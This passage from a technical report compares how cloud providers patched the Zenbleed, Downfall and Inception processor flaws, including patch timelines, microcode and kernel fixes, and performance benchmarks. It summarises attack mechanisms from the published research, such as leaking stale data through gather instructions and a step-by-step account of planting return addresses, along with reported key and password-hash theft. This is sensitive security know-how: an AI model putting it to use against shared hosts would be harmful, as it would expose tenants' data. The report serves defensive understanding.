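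| AWS, early notice | By 26 July | Patch to follow after testing | Not described | Not known | Wait |
| Linode | 26 July | Systems no longer vulnerable | "Recommended mitigations from AMD" | Hosts with Rome processors | Consider replacing secrets |
| AWS, final bulletin | 28 July, 3:30 p.m. PDT | All affected instances updated | Microcode | C5a, C5ad, G4ad, G5 | None |
| Equinix | Week of 24 July | Waiting for suppliers' firmware | Operating-system update or chicken bit | Bare-metal servers | Install the fix |
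| OVHcloud | Undated; guide edited 22 August | Cloud products "not impacted" | Operating-system update; network boot planned | 15 bare-metal ranges | Install the fix and restart |
| Hivelocity | Undated | Waiting for a BIOS update | Operating-system update | Bare-metal servers | Install the fix |

IONOS Cloud, a German provider, is missing because its *Vulnerability Register* has no Zenbleed entry. The register lists Downfall and Inception with the dates the company fixed them. Its earliest fix date is 14 August 2023, three weeks after Zenbleed became public. IONOS may have started the register that month, or it may have had no Zen 2 hosts.

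Web searches also turn up no statement about Zenbleed on the hosts of Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud, DigitalOcean, Hetzner, Vultr or Alibaba Cloud, so outsiders can't date their fixes. The lack of statements doesn't show that these companies were slow to patch, because they may have written to customers privately or posted notices that they later removed.

Azure is the most important gap because it certainly had affected machines. Wiz listed three Azure VM series that ran on Rome (HBv2, Da_v3 and Ea_v3) and noted on 26 July that Azure had not yet issued a bulletin. On its general support page about processor flaws, Microsoft assures customers that it has deployed mitigations across all its cloud services and that the infrastructure separating customers is protected. Even if that assurance covers Zenbleed, it doesn't include the date when Azure's Rome hosts received the microcode.

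Oracle's entry of 25 July concerns Oracle Linux, the operating system it distributes, but Oracle's cloud customers could easily mistake it for a statement about the hosts. DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud have both issued notices about other processor flaws, so neither had a fixed policy of silence. DigitalOcean explained how it had patched an earlier AMD flaw that let one VM freeze a processor core, and Alibaba Cloud (2023) told customers in November that it had upgraded its products against a new Intel flaw.

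### Why some providers were faster

Google had an advantage because its own researchers found Zenbleed and had tested AMD's trial microcode two months before the flaw became public. Wiz suspected that AMD's early release had caught other providers off guard while they were still planning their patches.

AWS's record later that year supports this suspicion. Intel disclosed a flaw in its server chips on 14 November 2023, and AWS wrote in *CVE-2023-23583* (2023), dated the same day, that it had already applied the new microcode to all affected instances. AWS could evidently finish before the public announcement when it had time to prepare. It isn't known whether AMD had warned AWS about Zenbleed, but AMD does warn cloud companies about some flaws. It told DigitalOcean about the core-freezing one a few weeks before DigitalOcean announced its fix.

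But advance notice doesn't explain the order in which the other providers finished. Neither cloudscale.ch nor UpCloud mentions any warning, and both finished days before AWS. They were small enough to test and patch everything in one evening, and a mistake would have affected fewer people. Linode took about two days and AWS four, which is consistent with larger fleets taking longer. Some of the extra time probably went on testing the update on more types of machine, as AWS's four families included two with GPUs.

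The sample is biased, however, because small providers have more reason to publicise an overnight patch than one that took two months. EGI (2023), whose advisories go to a network of research computing centres, provides some evidence about slower operators. EGI learned of Zenbleed on 25 July and decided the next day to alert its sites, but it didn't record updates for versions 8 and 9 of Red Hat's operating system until 21 September, or for version 7 until February 2024. A centre that waited for Red Hat's packages was therefore months behind cloudscale.ch, even if it had few servers.

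The choice of method probably affected the speed of the fix more than the number of servers did. cloudscale.ch installed the microcode on running hosts, so it didn't need to empty or restart them. Software makers often recommended a slower route. XCP-ng's *July 2023 Security Update* (2023), issued on 27 July for its Xen-based virtualisation system, delivered the Zenbleed microcode with an instruction to reboot every host. It added that a firmware update was still the better way to install the microcode.

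Garloff and Pataky also assumed that providers would restart. They called late loading very difficult to do safely and unsupported on most systems. On 29 August they told users of Sovereign Cloud Stack to expect their providers to reboot soon if they hadn't already. The platform's one-month limit for installing the Rome microcode had passed by that date, since Ubuntu, which those clouds normally run, had released it by 25 July. Any provider that hadn't rebooted by 8 August had a practical reason to wait a little longer, because one restart could install the fixes for all three flaws. Providers usually announce such work because moving a VM can slow it down and occasionally makes it fail.

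Waiting for firmware was the slowest way to get the fix. Equinix and Hivelocity were both expecting it in July, but AMD revised its target date for the Rome package on 14 September and delivered it in November, according to the change history in AMD's bulletin. The delay most harmed bare-metal customers who had left the problem to their provider. Those who ran Ubuntu or Debian could have had the Rome microcode in July by updating the operating system.

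Bare-metal providers also couldn't announce a finishing date the way AWS did, because each machine stayed vulnerable until its customer restarted it with the fix. The providers could publish instructions and prepare the firmware. AWS had its hosts ready the day the Intel flaw was disclosed in November, but it still asked customers with bare-metal instances to reboot or install the microcode themselves.

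Severity ratings don't explain the order in which providers patched. AMD rated Zenbleed medium, and UpCloud quoted a medium score in its announcement but patched its whole fleet on the first day. Google rated the flaw high. Wiz called its severity low in cloud environments because an attacker would already need to run code on the machine, providers had other protections in place, and they would probably patch quickly. The first reason is weak for shared hosts, where anyone can rent a VM. The third assumes fast patching, so it doesn't justify a delay.

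The Western Australian government's cybersecurity centre reached the opposite conclusion. Its advisory called the flaw "particularly critical" for VMs in cloud data centres because attackers on the same hardware could take data from them. That better describes the risk to a tenant on an unpatched host, although Wiz's lower rating is reasonable for any provider whose hypervisor actually keeps customers apart.

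### Another Zen 2 flaw in 2026

On 12 May 2026 AMD disclosed another flaw in the same generation of processors, CVE-2025-54518. According to AMD's *CPU OP Cache Corruption*, the flaw is in the cache where the core keeps decoded instructions. An attacker could corrupt instructions that run at a higher privilege level and so might gain unauthorized control, whereas Zenbleed only let attackers read data. AMD found the flaw itself and rated its severity 7.3 out of 10.

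Rome servers had microcode on the day Zenbleed was disclosed in 2023, while some Ryzen desktops did not get firmware until March 2024. For the newer flaw, the order was almost reversed. AMD scheduled the Ryzen firmware for delivery to computer makers between October and December 2025, months before it announced the flaw. Rome servers get no microcode or BIOS fix. AMD's bulletin instead lists an operating-system update and refers customers to their operating-system vendor.

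This puts the work back on the provider, which has to update the software that runs the host. Late-loading microcode made the overnight fixes of 2023 possible, but it can't help here. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-54518* lists both the kernel and the Xen hypervisor among the affected components. Whether customers notice depends on whether the provider can patch that software without restarting the host or can move their VMs elsewhere first.

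The danger appeared less immediate than in July 2023. In an assessment dated 15 May 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total. The assessment is included in the flaw's record in GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, which also links to an advisory from Xen's developers.

AMD, Red Hat and Xen published notices. A general web search found no response from a cloud provider, though providers may well have posted bulletins on their own sites. IONOS Cloud's register, which includes fixes made as late as August 2026, has no entry with AMD's score of 7.3. It lists two flaws scored 7.8, one of them fixed on 23 June 2026, and IONOS may have used a different score from AMD's.

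## Downfall: a costly microcode fix and the products that waited for it

Intel had 349 days to prepare for Downfall, while AMD had 70 for Zenbleed. Intel's microcode was ready on 8 August 2023, when the flaw became public, and Google and AWS told customers that day that they didn't need to do anything. But the fix slowed some software by a third or more, and Google didn't report two of its products fixed until June 2024.

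### How gather leaks another program's data

Programs often need values scattered across memory, such as selected entries in a large table. Intel's gather instruction loads up to 16 of them at once into one vector register. The processor takes shortcuts to do this quickly. *Downfall*, Moghimi's paper introducing the flaw, describes some likely ones, such as reading several locations in parallel and keeping the values already fetched if something interrupts the instruction halfway.

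Moghimi found that the core holds these partial results in a small internal buffer, which its two threads share and which many other vector instructions also fill. When gather is delayed or hits an error, the core may pass whatever the buffer already contains to the next instructions so that they can start work. The core later discards that work, but by then those instructions have used stale data, which may belong to another program.

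The attacker starts a slow memory read, which gives transient instructions more time to run. The attacker then runs gather on an address that the core can't serve from its cache, and gather passes some stale bytes to the next instructions. Those instructions use each byte's value to choose one of 256 memory blocks and load it into the cache. The attacker then times a read of every block, and the fast one reveals the byte.

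Downfall can steal data from programs that don't use gather. Moghimi ran 1,604 kinds of memory instruction on one thread of a laptop chip while attacking from the other, and 850 of them leaked data. They included ordinary vector reads, the built-in encryption instructions and the instruction that copies blocks of memory. Plain reads of single values didn't leak directly, but the operating system saves and restores a program's registers when it interrupts the program, and those operations leak too.

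Downfall takes one more step to exploit than Zenbleed, because the attacker has to recover the data by timing the cache. But Google noted that Downfall leaks more data, a whole vector register of up to 512 bits, while Zenbleed leaks only the upper half of a 256-bit register.

Existing defences didn't stop Downfall. Since the leaks of 2018 and 2019, operating systems have cleared some of the core's internal buffers when they switch between programs. Moghimi cleared every buffer he could on four processors, and all four still leaked data.

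### What Moghimi demonstrated

Moghimi's most relevant experiment for cloud customers used two VMs on the two threads of one core. In the victim VM, the encryption program OpenSSL encrypted a stream of random data with AES, a cipher that expands its key into "round keys" and loads them again for every block. The attacker's VM collected 8-byte pieces of leaked data for ten seconds and kept the pieces that recurred, since the random data never repeated. Trying combinations of those pieces then gave the key. Over 100 keys, the first attempt succeeded every time for 128-bit AES and 86% of the time for 256-bit AES, and repeating the attack recovered the rest.

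Moghimi also read data from the Linux kernel. An attacker could ask the kernel to copy zero bytes from a chosen address, which should do nothing, but the processor fetched data from that address anyway and left it where the gather instruction could leak it. Moghimi read 238 bytes of kernel text this way in an average of 1.37 seconds. However, he had added the vulnerable copying code to the kernel himself, which weakens the test. He counted 25,992 calls to the standard copying function in Linux's own source code, but left open how many of them an attacker could use.

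Moghimi measured the leak's speed by having one program deliberately send data and another receive it through the flaw. The table gives the best rate on each processor.

| Processor | Type | Best rate (bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Core i7-1165G7 (Tiger Lake) | Laptop | 5,870 |
| Xeon Gold 6230 (Cascade Lake) | Server | 2,570 |
| Core i7-8650U (Kaby Lake) | Laptop | 70 |
| Xeon Silver 4314 (Ice Lake) | Server | 58 |

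Moghimi had tuned the code for the Tiger Lake laptop chip and didn't investigate why the Ice Lake server was so much slower. Real attacks would also be slower than these tests, because the victim wouldn't cooperate. Even so, 58 bytes per second is nearly two 256-bit keys every second.

The attacker and the victim must share a core, either at the same time on its two threads or by taking turns on one. Moghimi assigned both programs to chosen cores, but a cloud customer can't choose which core a neighbour uses. An Intel spokesperson, quoted in TechTarget's *Google unveils 'Downfall' attacks, vulnerability in Intel chips* (2023), said the attack would be "very complex to pull off" outside a laboratory. Moghimi (2023), on the website he made for the flaw, called it "highly practical" and wrote that the key theft had taken him two weeks to develop. He has the better case for hosts where different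 customers' VMs run side by side on one core, but the evidence is thinner for hosts that keep customers off each other's cores, because he demonstrated key theft between VMs only on sibling threads.

Downfall affects Core processors and three generations of Xeon server chips, including those code-named Skylake, Cascade Lake and Ice Lake. Ice Lake was still Intel's newest Xeon Scalable line at the start of 2023. Intel confirmed that Ice Lake's successor, Sapphire Rapids, is not affected. Moghimi thought this was a side effect of a redesign, not a deliberate defence. His preliminary tests on AMD's Zen 2 found no leak.

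### The fix and its off switch

Intel's microcode stops gather instructions from passing transient results to later instructions. Stale data may remain in the core, but the attacker's code can no longer read it. The protection is on by default. According to Intel's advisory for the flaw, *2023.3 IPU* (2023), system software can turn it off by setting bit 4 of a control register, to avoid the slowdown on programs that use gather heavily.

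On a shared host, the provider decides whether to set that bit. The fix restrains the attacker's gather instructions, so a tenant who switched it off would gain speed but put other tenants at risk. The Linux kernel's documentation warns hypervisor makers not to let guests control the setting, since a tenant could disable the fix, steal data and then enable it again. Intel's microcode also includes a lock bit that keeps the fix on. Intel told TechTarget that many customers might choose to disable the fix after reviewing the risk, but that public cloud customers should ask their provider whether they could.

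The owner of a whole server can choose to turn the fix off. Red Hat's *Gather Data Sampling vulnerability (GDS)* describes this as reasonable on a machine that serves one customer and runs no untrusted code. Moghimi called it "a bad idea" even for people whose software never uses gather, because ordinary copying still puts their data within an attacker's reach. They would also gain very little speed. Microsoft at first published instructions for disabling the fix in Windows but removed them on 1 September because the option no longer existed, according to the change log in its *KB5029778* (2023).

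Most hosts can load the microcode from their operating system, and providers could late-load it without a reboot. The exception is servers that offer SGX, Intel's protected enclaves, whose contents even the operating system shouldn't be able to read. Moghimi had stolen the key that enclaves use to prove their identity to remote customers. For these servers, Intel recommended updating the copy of the microcode in the firmware, which meant providers again had to wait for a BIOS update.

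### What the fix costs

Intel warned that some workloads could slow down by up to 50%. Larabel (2023), in *Initial Benchmarks Of The Intel Downfall Mitigation Performance Impact*, published the first independent tests on the Linux site Phoronix a day after disclosure. He noted that fixes for earlier processor flaws had mostly slowed programs that often call the operating system or move a lot of data in and out. Downfall's fix can slow pure computation if a program uses gather instructions in the loops where it spends most of its time.

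The table gives his results, taken from the Tom's Hardware summary *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show*. OSPRay and OpenVKL are graphics-rendering software, DeepSparse and NCNN run neural networks, and QMCPACK simulates materials at the quantum level.

| Processor | Software | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two Xeon Platinum 8380 (Ice Lake) | OSPRay | Up to 34% |
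| Two Xeon Platinum 8380 (Ice Lake) | DeepSparse, NCNN, QMCPACK | Up to 17% |
| Two Xeon Platinum 8380 (Ice Lake) | OpenVKL | About 6% |
| Xeon Gold 6226R (Cascade Lake) | OSPRay | Up to 33% |
| Xeon Gold 6226R (Cascade Lake) | DeepSparse | Up to 20% |
| Core i7-1165G7 (Tiger Lake) | OSPRay | 19% to 39% |
| Core i7-1165G7 (Tiger Lake) | OpenVKL | 11% |

In a later Phoronix test, *The Downfall Mitigation Impact For Xeon E-2300 Series On Linux 6.5*, a small Xeon server ran the affected programs, including DeepSparse, at about 91% of its speed before the mitigation.

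Red Hat found much smaller slowdowns. In its tests, a worst-case microbenchmark slowed down significantly, but more realistic programs that use gather lost only a few per cent of their performance. These results are compatible with Larabel's, because he was looking for software that the fix had slowed and reported what he found. Red Hat didn't name its test programs, so readers can't check how typical they were. Ubuntu's *GDS Downfall* (2023) takes a middle position, stating that most software should barely change in speed but that machine-learning libraries, numerical libraries, rendering software and some scientific programs could slow down significantly.

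A 20% drop in speed makes a job take 25% longer, and a tenant who rents by the hour pays for the extra time. Red Hat also warned that on Skylake processors the new microcode permanently slows CLWB, an instruction that writes changed data from the cache back to main memory, even if the owner disables the Downfall fix.

### What nearly a year's notice allowed

Moghimi reported the flaw to Intel on 24 August 2022, and Intel asked him to keep it secret until August 2023. TechTarget attributed the long wait to the time needed to study the flaw and its implications. The disclosure came a day before his talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

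With Moghimi's permission, Intel shared his paper with other processor and software companies during the embargo. Xen's developers had to change how the hypervisor reports processor features to its guests. This was a large job, and they had been working on it in earnest and in public since March, five months before the disclosure. On 8 August Intel published the microcode for anyone to download. With Zenbleed, by contrast, AMD had released the server fix early, but most desktop owners had to wait months for theirs.

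The long embargo left customers exposed without knowing it, and someone else could have found the flaw in that time. Transynther, an existing tool for discovering such leaks, had missed the flaw because it never generated gather instructions. When Moghimi changed the tool to test gather, it found the leak within 1,000 tests. An attacker could have found it by making the same small change, and Moghimi warned that ordinary antivirus software can't detect an attack. In August 2022 all of Intel's Xeon Scalable chips were vulnerable, but by the disclosure it was selling Sapphire Rapids, which was not. There is no evidence that this influenced the disclosure date.

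The notice didn't reach everyone. Ubuntu had the Zenbleed microcode for Rome servers within a day of disclosure, but it released Intel's Downfall microcode on 14 August, six days after Intel did, and released updated kernels on 29 August. SecurityWeek's *Companies Respond to ‘Downfall’ Intel CPU Vulnerability* reported that HP and Lenovo had only started to release their updates, and that the storage maker NetApp was still working out which of its products were vulnerable.

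### When the providers fixed Downfall

Google published bulletin GCP-2023-024 on the day of disclosure. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), the company had already applied all available patches to the Google Cloud server fleet, and customers didn't need to do anything. Moghimi worked at Google by then, but his paper lists the University of California, San Diego as his affiliation, so it isn't clear whether Google knew of the flaw as early as Intel did.

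AWS posted statement AWS-2023-007 at 1 p.m. Pacific time the same day. According to AWS's *CVE-2022-40982* (2023), the flaw did not affect customers' data or instances, which AWS protected "through microcode and software based mitigations". AWS also credited the general design of its infrastructure. It had named the instance families and the update in its final Zenbleed bulletin, but this time it did not name the affected instances or give the date of the work. Customers could reasonably conclude that they were safe on 8 August, but they could not tell when AWS had installed the microcode.

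Azure seems to have published nothing about Zenbleed on its hosts, but it addressed Downfall in a reply dated 14 August on a support-forum thread, Microsoft's *When will the Azure DC\*s machines with SGX get a firmware update* (2023). Microsoft wrote that it had rolled out updates to its cloud infrastructure, and that the flaw had affected some VM types on Skylake, Cascade Lake and Ice Lake processors. Only customers who had opted out of automatic updates by setting their own maintenance schedule needed to act. The date of the reply isn't necessarily the date Azure finished the rollout. SecurityWeek also reported the rollout in its round-up of responses, so Microsoft may have announced it elsewhere.

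OVHcloud gave the clearest record of when each product was fixed. According to the dated edits in its *Mitigate the Downfall Vulnerability on a Dedicated Server* (2023), the company declared its public cloud and web hosting "fully mitigated" on 11 August, three days after disclosure. Its Nutanix product, which uses another company's virtualisation software, followed on 16 August. OVHcloud was still adding to its list of affected bare-metal ranges on 21 August, so some customers who had to protect their own servers didn't learn for almost two weeks that they were at risk.

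UpCloud had fixed Zenbleed within hours. On 22 August, Ruostemaa (2023) announced in *New Intel CPU vulnerability GDS/Downfall* that the company had applied the Downfall microcode across its cloud without interrupting customers. UpCloud may have finished well before the post, as it had with Zenbleed. Ruostemaa wrote that the company began to evaluate the update after the flaw became public, which strongly suggests it had no advance notice. He also told customers that Intel had given no estimate of the slowdown, although the 50% figure had been public for two weeks.

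IONOS Cloud's *Downfall* reports only that the company had "initiated the required steps" and was still investigating which products the flaw affected. The company's separate vulnerability register dates the fix, and no date in it is earlier than 14 August, so IONOS finished at least six days after disclosure.

| Provider | Date (2023) | Claim | Customer action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 8 August | Server fleet already patched; five products waiting for partners | None |
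| AWS | 8 August, 1 p.m. PDT | Customers not affected | None |
| OVHcloud | 11 August | Public cloud and web hosting fully mitigated | None stated for these products |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 14 August | Updates rolled out | Only for customers who opted out of automatic updates |
| OVHcloud | 16 August | Nutanix product fully mitigated | None stated |
| UpCloud | 22 August | Microcode applied across its cloud | None |
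| IONOS Cloud | Undated; fixed 14 August or later | Steps initiated | None stated |

Small companies had finished responding to Zenbleed while AWS was still testing. For Downfall, the two providers that announced a complete answer on the first day were among the largest in the world, while UpCloud took up to two weeks. Fleet size can't explain both results, but advance notice can if Intel or its partners told the largest clouds and left out the smaller ones. UpCloud may also have felt less urgency because Downfall affected only part of its infrastructure, while Zenbleed affected most of it, and because the fix could slow customers' software.

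### The products Google could not patch itself

Google's claim to have applied "all available patches" left room for exceptions, and the bulletin named five products that needed updates from partners and vendors:

- Google Cloud VMware Engine, which runs VMware's software on servers that each serve one customer
- Bare Metal Solution, which rents out whole physical servers
- Evolved Packet Core, software for running mobile phone networks
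- Google Distributed Cloud Hosted, which puts Google's cloud services on hardware at a customer's own site
- Google Distributed Cloud Edge, which does the same on a smaller scale, near where customers produce their data

VMware Engine got its own bulletin that day, GCP-2023-025. Google Cloud acknowledged that the service used vulnerable processors and promised to install its partners' patches over "the next several weeks". It argued that its way of running the service added no risk, because it never placed two customers on one server. That addresses attacks by other customers, but not attacks between a customer's own VMs, for instance when an attacker has broken into one that faces the internet.

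Google promised to update the main bulletin as it fixed the five products. On 10 August it added only a version number for ChromeOS, its laptop operating system. It next updated the bulletin on 4 June 2024, 301 days after disclosure, to report that it had updated the two "missing" Distributed Cloud products. The word "missing" suggests that Google considered the other three finished by then, but neither bulletin gives a date for them, so a VMware Engine customer can't tell from these records when the several weeks ended. Google could also have fixed the Distributed Cloud products before June and recorded it late.

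Google didn't explain the ten-month wait, but it did describe the cause, which was its reliance on the hardware manufacturer for updates. When Intel disclosed another flaw that needed new microcode in November 2023, Google wrote that Distributed Cloud Edge required an update from the manufacturer. Google's bulletin still listed the Downfall fix for Edge as outstanding, so the product was waiting for two sets of microcode.

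The microcode had been on a public website since August. Google controls the software that runs the hosts in its main fleet, so it can install microcode without anyone else's approval. A product built on another company's server usually has to wait for that company to build and test a BIOS update, and then for a restart. If the server is in a customer's building, the customer may have a say in when it restarts. VMware's users depended on this slower process, as did owners of Windows machines, who Microsoft said would typically get the microcode from the computer's manufacturer.

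Google's record for 2026 shows the same split. On 12 May, the day AMD disclosed the Zen 2 instruction-cache flaw, Google announced that it had deployed fixes across its infrastructure. On 7 August it reported that it had live-patched every host affected by a flaw in the KVM hypervisor. But after Broadcom, which now owns VMware, issued patches for several VMware flaws in July, Google was still applying them to VMware Engine when it published its bulletins on the 29th and 31st. Google rated those flaws critical and advised customers to watch their workloads for unusual activity in the meantime.

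## Inception: a fix shared between provider and customer

Inception and Downfall became public on the same day, 8 August 2023. Google told its cloud customers they didn't need to do anything about Downfall, but advised some to check for an Inception fix from the maker of their operating system. Microcode alone could stop Zenbleed and Downfall for all the software on a host, but Inception also requires changes to the kernel, the core of an operating system. Every VM has its own kernel, which the provider normally doesn't control.

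### How an attacker plants a return address

A function ends with a return instruction, which sends the processor back to where the function was called. That address is in memory and may take a while to arrive, so the core keeps its own short list of recent return addresses and works ahead from the latest one. AMD calls this list the return address predictor. It has 31 entries on Zen 1 and Zen 2 processors and 32 on Zen 3 and Zen 4.

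The core also keeps a table of where earlier jumps and calls led, called the branch target buffer. It consults this table before it has decoded the next instruction, so it can predict a call where the program contains no call at all. Three researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, built an attack on this weakness. Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi (2023), in *Inception*, describe these steps:

1. The attacker's program runs a jump that creates a table entry matching an ordinary instruction in the kernel. The entry points to a second location in the kernel.
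2. The program runs a call that creates an entry matching the second location and pointing back to that same location. Programs may not jump into the kernel, so both attempts cause errors, but the program catches them and the entries stay in the table.
3. The program requests a service from the kernel. When the kernel reaches the ordinary instruction, the core predicts a jump to the second location and a call there. Each predicted call adds a return address to the list. Because the call appears to lead back to itself, the core adds the same address repeatedly until it decodes the real instruction and finds that it is neither a jump nor a call.
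4. The core discards this work, but some of the false addresses stay in the list. When the kernel later returns from a function, the core works ahead from the planted address.

The attacker chooses an address where the kernel already has code that loads a value and uses it to pick another memory location. As with Downfall, the attacker then times the cache to work out the value.

Existing defences assumed that an attacker had finished planting false predictions before a program entered the kernel, so they cleared or blocked those predictions on entry. Inception adds false return addresses to the processor's list of predicted return addresses after the kernel has started running. Automatic IBRS, a newer defence in Zen 4, should stop the kernel from following predictions learned from ordinary programs. It didn't stop Inception, and the researchers think this is because it takes effect only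 after the core has decoded an instruction, when the list has already changed.

On Zen 1 and Zen 2, the core recovers from the false entries unless the attacker replaces the whole list. The loop in step 3 fills only 18 of the list's 31 places, but when both threads of a core are busy, each thread has a list of 15 places. The attacker therefore runs a second program on the other thread to shorten the list. This isn't necessary on Zen 3 and Zen 4, because the core uses some of the false entries even when other entries are intact.

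### What the researchers demonstrated

Trujillo and colleagues tested six AMD processors, covering Zen 1 to Zen 4, and seven from Intel. Discarded calls could corrupt the return list on all the AMD chips but none of the Intel ones. The researchers reported their findings to both companies in February 2023.

The researchers ran the complete attack on two machines, both using Linux 5.19 with all its existing defences turned on. An EPYC 7252, a Zen 2 server chip, leaked 126 bytes per second, and about 90% of the data was correct. A Ryzen 7 7700X, a Zen 4 desktop chip, leaked 39 bytes per second with 93.5% accuracy. The researchers also ran the attack on all eight cores of each machine to search its memory for the root password hash, a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. They found it on the EPYC in all ten attempts, in a median time of under 12 minutes, and on the Ryzen in six of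 ten attempts, with a median of 40 minutes.

The Inception paper doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on Zen 3, the design used in third-generation EPYC servers. The researchers could redirect the kernel's returns there, but they found no suitable code for leaking the data in the version of Linux they tested. Other versions may contain such code, so the failure doesn't mean Zen 3 is safe.

In all these tests, an ordinary program attacked the kernel of the operating system it was running on. The researchers didn't attack a host from inside a VM. In *A Note About the Potential Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO) Vulnerability*, which uses AMD's own name for the flaw, the company stated that one VM couldn't attack another. It also called the overall risk low in typical production environments, since an attacker must tailor the code to the processor, operating system, kernel version and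 workload.

The Zen 3 result shows that the practical difficulty is real, but AMD's statement about VMs is harder to accept. *Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists attacks between VMs, and from a VM on its host, among those the fixes address. A successful attack on the host could also expose other tenants. Trujillo and colleagues read data through the region where the Linux kernel maps the machine's physical memory, which on a host can include the memory of other customers' VMs. No one had demonstrated such an attack with Inception at disclosure, but a provider couldn't responsibly rely on that.

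An attacker must know the kernel version, and this requirement also protects hosts better than it protects customers. A provider can keep the details of its host kernel private, while many customers run a standard Linux distribution whose kernel anyone can download and study.

### Why the fix has several parts

In 2018, AMD and Intel responded to Spectre, an earlier family of transient-execution flaws, by adding an instruction that flushes the branch predictor, called the indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB). Trujillo and colleagues found that it removed every kind of prediction on Zen 1 and Zen 2. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, it left predictions for direct branches, whose destination is written into the instruction itself, so an attacker could plant predictions that survived the flush. The researchers had become suspicious because IBPB took only 738 cycles on Zen 3, compared with 1,306 on Zen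 2.

AMD's new microcode for Zen 3 and Zen 4 makes the flush complete. Zen 1 and Zen 2 don't need the update. But the microcode doesn't trigger the flush, so the kernel or hypervisor must trigger it at the right moments or protect its return instructions in another way. The provider has to do this on the host and the customer inside the VM.

Linux offers several settings, and they don't all protect the same boundaries:

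| Linux setting | What it does | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode only | Makes the existing flushes complete | Programs from one another and VMs from one another |
| Safe RET (the default) | Changes how the kernel returns from functions | The kernel from its programs and the host from its VMs |
| IBPB | Flushes each time a program or VM hands control to the kernel | The same as safe RET |
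| IBPB on VMEXIT | Flushes only when a VM hands control to the host | The host from its VMs |

Safe RET sends every return in the kernel through a short piece of code that deliberately makes the core mispredict, so that it always speculatively executes from a harmless location. In an example in the later Linux kernel documentation, the processor mispredicted all of the kernel's roughly 137,000 returns over ten seconds with safe RET on, but only 4,074 of 201,627 with it off.

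The kernel's developers wrote the fourth setting for cloud providers. A host that runs only the provider's trusted programs doesn't need protection from them, so it can flush only when control passes from a VM to the host. Xen flushes at the same point on Zen 3 and Zen 4 hosts.

Linux's original status messages could mislead administrators. In 2023, a machine with the microcode but no kernel protection showed "Mitigation: microcode", although programs and VMs could still attack its kernel. Later versions show "Vulnerable: Microcode, no safe RET" for the same state. Installing only the microcode was enough for Zenbleed, but for Inception it would leave the host exposed to its tenants.

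### What the protection costs

Larabel benchmarked three of the settings on an EPYC 7763, a 64-core Zen 3 server processor. The table compares safe RET and IBPB, both with the new microcode, against an unprotected kernel. It uses the raw results Larabel published in *AMD EPYC 7763 1P spec_rstack_overflow*.

| Workload | Loss of speed with safe RET | Loss of speed with IBPB |
|---|---|---|
| MariaDB database, 4,096 clients | 29% | 54% |
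| PostgreSQL database, read-only, 800 clients | 12% | 45% |
| RocksDB database, random reads and writes | 4% | 28% |
| nginx web server, 1,000 connections | 14% | 19% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel, default configuration | 16% | 22% |
| TensorFlow, running the ResNet-50 image model | 12% | 2% |
| DeepSparse, running the BERT-Large language model | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Blender, rendering a scene | None | 1% |

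IBPB slowed databases the most, probably because they call the kernel so often and each call triggers a flush. Programs that spend nearly all their time on their own calculations, such as Blender, barely slowed down. TensorFlow was an exception because safe RET, the default, slowed it much more than flushing did, so the default isn't the fastest choice for every machine. The two AI programs also differed from each other, so an operator would need to test its own software.

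The most widely reported figure was the 54% performance loss in MariaDB, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Inception Fix Causes Up to 54% Performance Drop*. That result came from the IBPB mitigation, which Linux doesn't use by default. A customer who only updated the kernel would have lost 29% on the same test, and much less on most others.

Trujillo and colleagues had measured how much flushing could slow older chips. They ran UnixBench, a set of 12 tests, with a flush at every entry to the kernel. The overall score fell by almost half on their Zen 2 EPYC with all cores busy, and by about 70% on a Zen 1 desktop chip using a single core. The score fell much less on their Zen 3 chip, but they tested it before the new microcode, when the flush was incomplete.

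None of these benchmarks measures the slowdown a provider would see, because Larabel didn't test flushing only on exit from a VM. That slowdown depends on how often VMs exit to the host. If a VM exited 10,000 times a second on a 3 GHz core, and each flush took the 1,306 cycles measured on Zen 2, the flushes would use about 0.4% of the core's time. The core would lose some more time rebuilding its predictions. A provider could accept this slowdown far more easily than one of 54%, and customers might not notice it.

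### What the customer has to do

New microcode on the host protected all programs on a core, even two inside the same VM, against Zenbleed and Downfall, so a provider could truthfully tell its customers that they didn't need to do anything.

With Inception, the provider can flush the predictor when control passes from a VM to the host, and again before another tenant's VM takes over the core. But when a program inside a VM requests a service from that VM's own kernel, control normally doesn't pass to the host, so the hypervisor can't flush the predictor. It also can't rewrite the return instructions in the customer's kernel. An attacker who controls one program in the VM could therefore still read the VM's kernel memory, even on a fully patched host. To prevent this, the customer has to install an updated kernel and restart the VM.

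The VM's kernel also protects programs from one another by flushing the predictor between them, but on Zen 3 and Zen 4 this flush is complete only if the provider has installed the new microcode on the host. By default, Linux flushes only around programs that request it. Customers can extend the flush to all programs by starting the kernel with `spectre_v2_user=on`.

The hypervisor must also pass the processor's feature bits to the VM correctly. AMD's *Technical Update Regarding Speculative Return Stack Overflow* (2023), written for developers of operating systems and hypervisors, defines new bits that software can read to check whether a processor is vulnerable and what it supports. As with Downfall, a VM gets only the bits its hypervisor reports, so if the hypervisor hides these, Linux in the VM may report that microcode is missing when the host has it.

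Many customers had little reason to hurry. If a VM runs only one company's own software, an attacker must first get code running inside it. The danger is greater on a VM that runs code from strangers, such as a shared web server, a service that builds and tests other people's software, or a machine that runs containers for several clients. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a successful attack from one could expose the others.

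How quickly customers could act depended on their operating system's maker. Red Hat opened its record of the flaw on 16 May 2023, 12 weeks before disclosure (Keshri, 2023). The record lists related security updates as late as 13 August 2024, more than a year after disclosure. Some of these updates may repeat the fix for older releases, so most customers did not necessarily wait a year. Still, a customer's VM could have run a vulnerable kernel for months on a fully protected host.

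### What the providers told customers

Google Cloud published bulletin GCP-2023-023 on the day of disclosure. It had already applied fixes to its server fleet, including the hosts behind its VM service, Compute Engine. It advised customers who run untrusted code inside a VM ("intra-instance untrusted code execution") to consider their operating system's mitigations and to ask the system's maker for details. Google rated Inception "moderate" and Downfall "high".

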